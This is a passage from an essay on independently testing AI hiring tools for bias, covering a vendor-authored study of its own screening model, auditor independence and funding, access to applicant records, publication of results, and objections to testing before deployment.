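In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared a commercial screening model called Match Score with general models from OpenAI, Google and others. On about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, Match Score was better at predicting who had succeeded (an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best general model). Its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, compared with 0.809 or lower for the general models. They advise against using general models for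 hiring without extensive safeguards.

All four authors work for Eightfold.ai, which makes Match Score. The paper discloses this, and it doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the company chose the data, the prompt and the measures. Match Score had learned from hiring data, while the general models got no training for the task. If employers saw Match Scores when they made the decisions that the test counted as success, that would favour Match Score further. The evaluation also pooled many roles. On gender, GPT-4o had a better ratio (0.997) than Match Score (0.933). An outsider might have reached the same conclusion, but Match Score is proprietary, so nobody can check by rerunning the test without the company's help.

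An evaluator's independence depends first on how it is paid. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites strong evidence that an audit's quality can suffer when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Paying the auditor in full before it reports its findings, as pymetrics did, helps. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of leading AI companies, warns that auditors may still expect future work to depend on a favourable result. Its remedies include public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. For hiring tools, a regulator could assign the auditor and charge the vendor for the audit.

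The evaluator also needs individual records, and should choose them itself. *Access Denied* (2025) found that auditors can assess fairness under strong privacy guarantees if they accept less detailed data, such as totals with random noise added. That would work poorly here because noise distorts results most for positions with few applicants. A secure system that lets the evaluator analyse records without copying them would protect applicants and keep the detail. The Barcelona audit had five years of records but not TalentClue's ranking method or the results of any fairness tests by the vendor. Its funding restricted it to bias and fairness, so it did not assess privacy or governance.

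The contract should let the evaluator publish whatever it finds, after giving the vendor a fixed time to correct errors. Registering the test beforehand would let outsiders notice if the results never appear. The full study should be public because summaries can misstate the results. For example, Sapia.ai, a vendor of AI hiring software, says on its page *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* that the 2024 experiments found a 36% increase in women applying. In the paper, 36% is the reduction in the gap between men's and women's completion rates. Women's completion rate also rose, by 35%, but these women had already expressed interest in the job.

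### Objections to testing first

Cost is a weak reason to skip the computer tests. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that 1,000 judgements by GPT-4o cost about $10.50, so judging both résumés in 1,200 pairs would have cost about $25, plus the evaluator's time. A trial is much more expensive, mainly because someone has to keep good records for months. An employer that only wants tidier advertisements can reasonably skip the trial, provided it doesn't claim that the new wording made its hiring fairer.

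Employers also worry that if they collect applicants' race, sex or age, a rejected applicant could accuse them of using the information. Counterfactual tests avoid this problem because the applicants are invented. For replays and trials, the evaluator can collect the data through a voluntary survey. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* recommends storing such data separately so that protected traits never reach the scoring system. A bad result could also become evidence in court, so an employer should take legal advice before testing. But not testing doesn't remove the adverse impact, and an applicant who sues may obtain the records anyway.

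Vendors could tune a tool to pass a known test, much as a rewriter can remove every word on a published list. The evaluator should therefore keep its résumés secret, replace them regularly and test the version that customers use. Tuning a tool to pass a trial is harder because the vendor would have to change what happens to real applicants.

Laboratory tests miss much of what happens in live use. Recruiters may ignore a tool's advice or follow it too readily, and applicants may react to the tool's presence. Kaya and Bogers (2026) found in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters searching by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than those produced by AI alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. A test of the AI alone would have underrated that combination.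 Such a test can justify rejecting a tool if an employer plans to let it decide alone, but if recruiters will work with the tool, the evaluator has to test them together.

Testing a tool before using it can prolong human bias. If recruiters pass over qualified Black applicants today, a year spent testing a fairer tool means another year of those rejections. This is the most serious objection to a trial, and a good reason to test quickly and to start with the employers whose own gaps are largest. It doesn't justify skipping the trial, though, because not everyone has to wait for the results. Once the tool has passed the computer tests, the employer can immediately use it for a randomly chosen half of its vacancies. Applicants for those vacancies benefit from the first day if the tool is fairer, and the other applicants are protected if it is worse.
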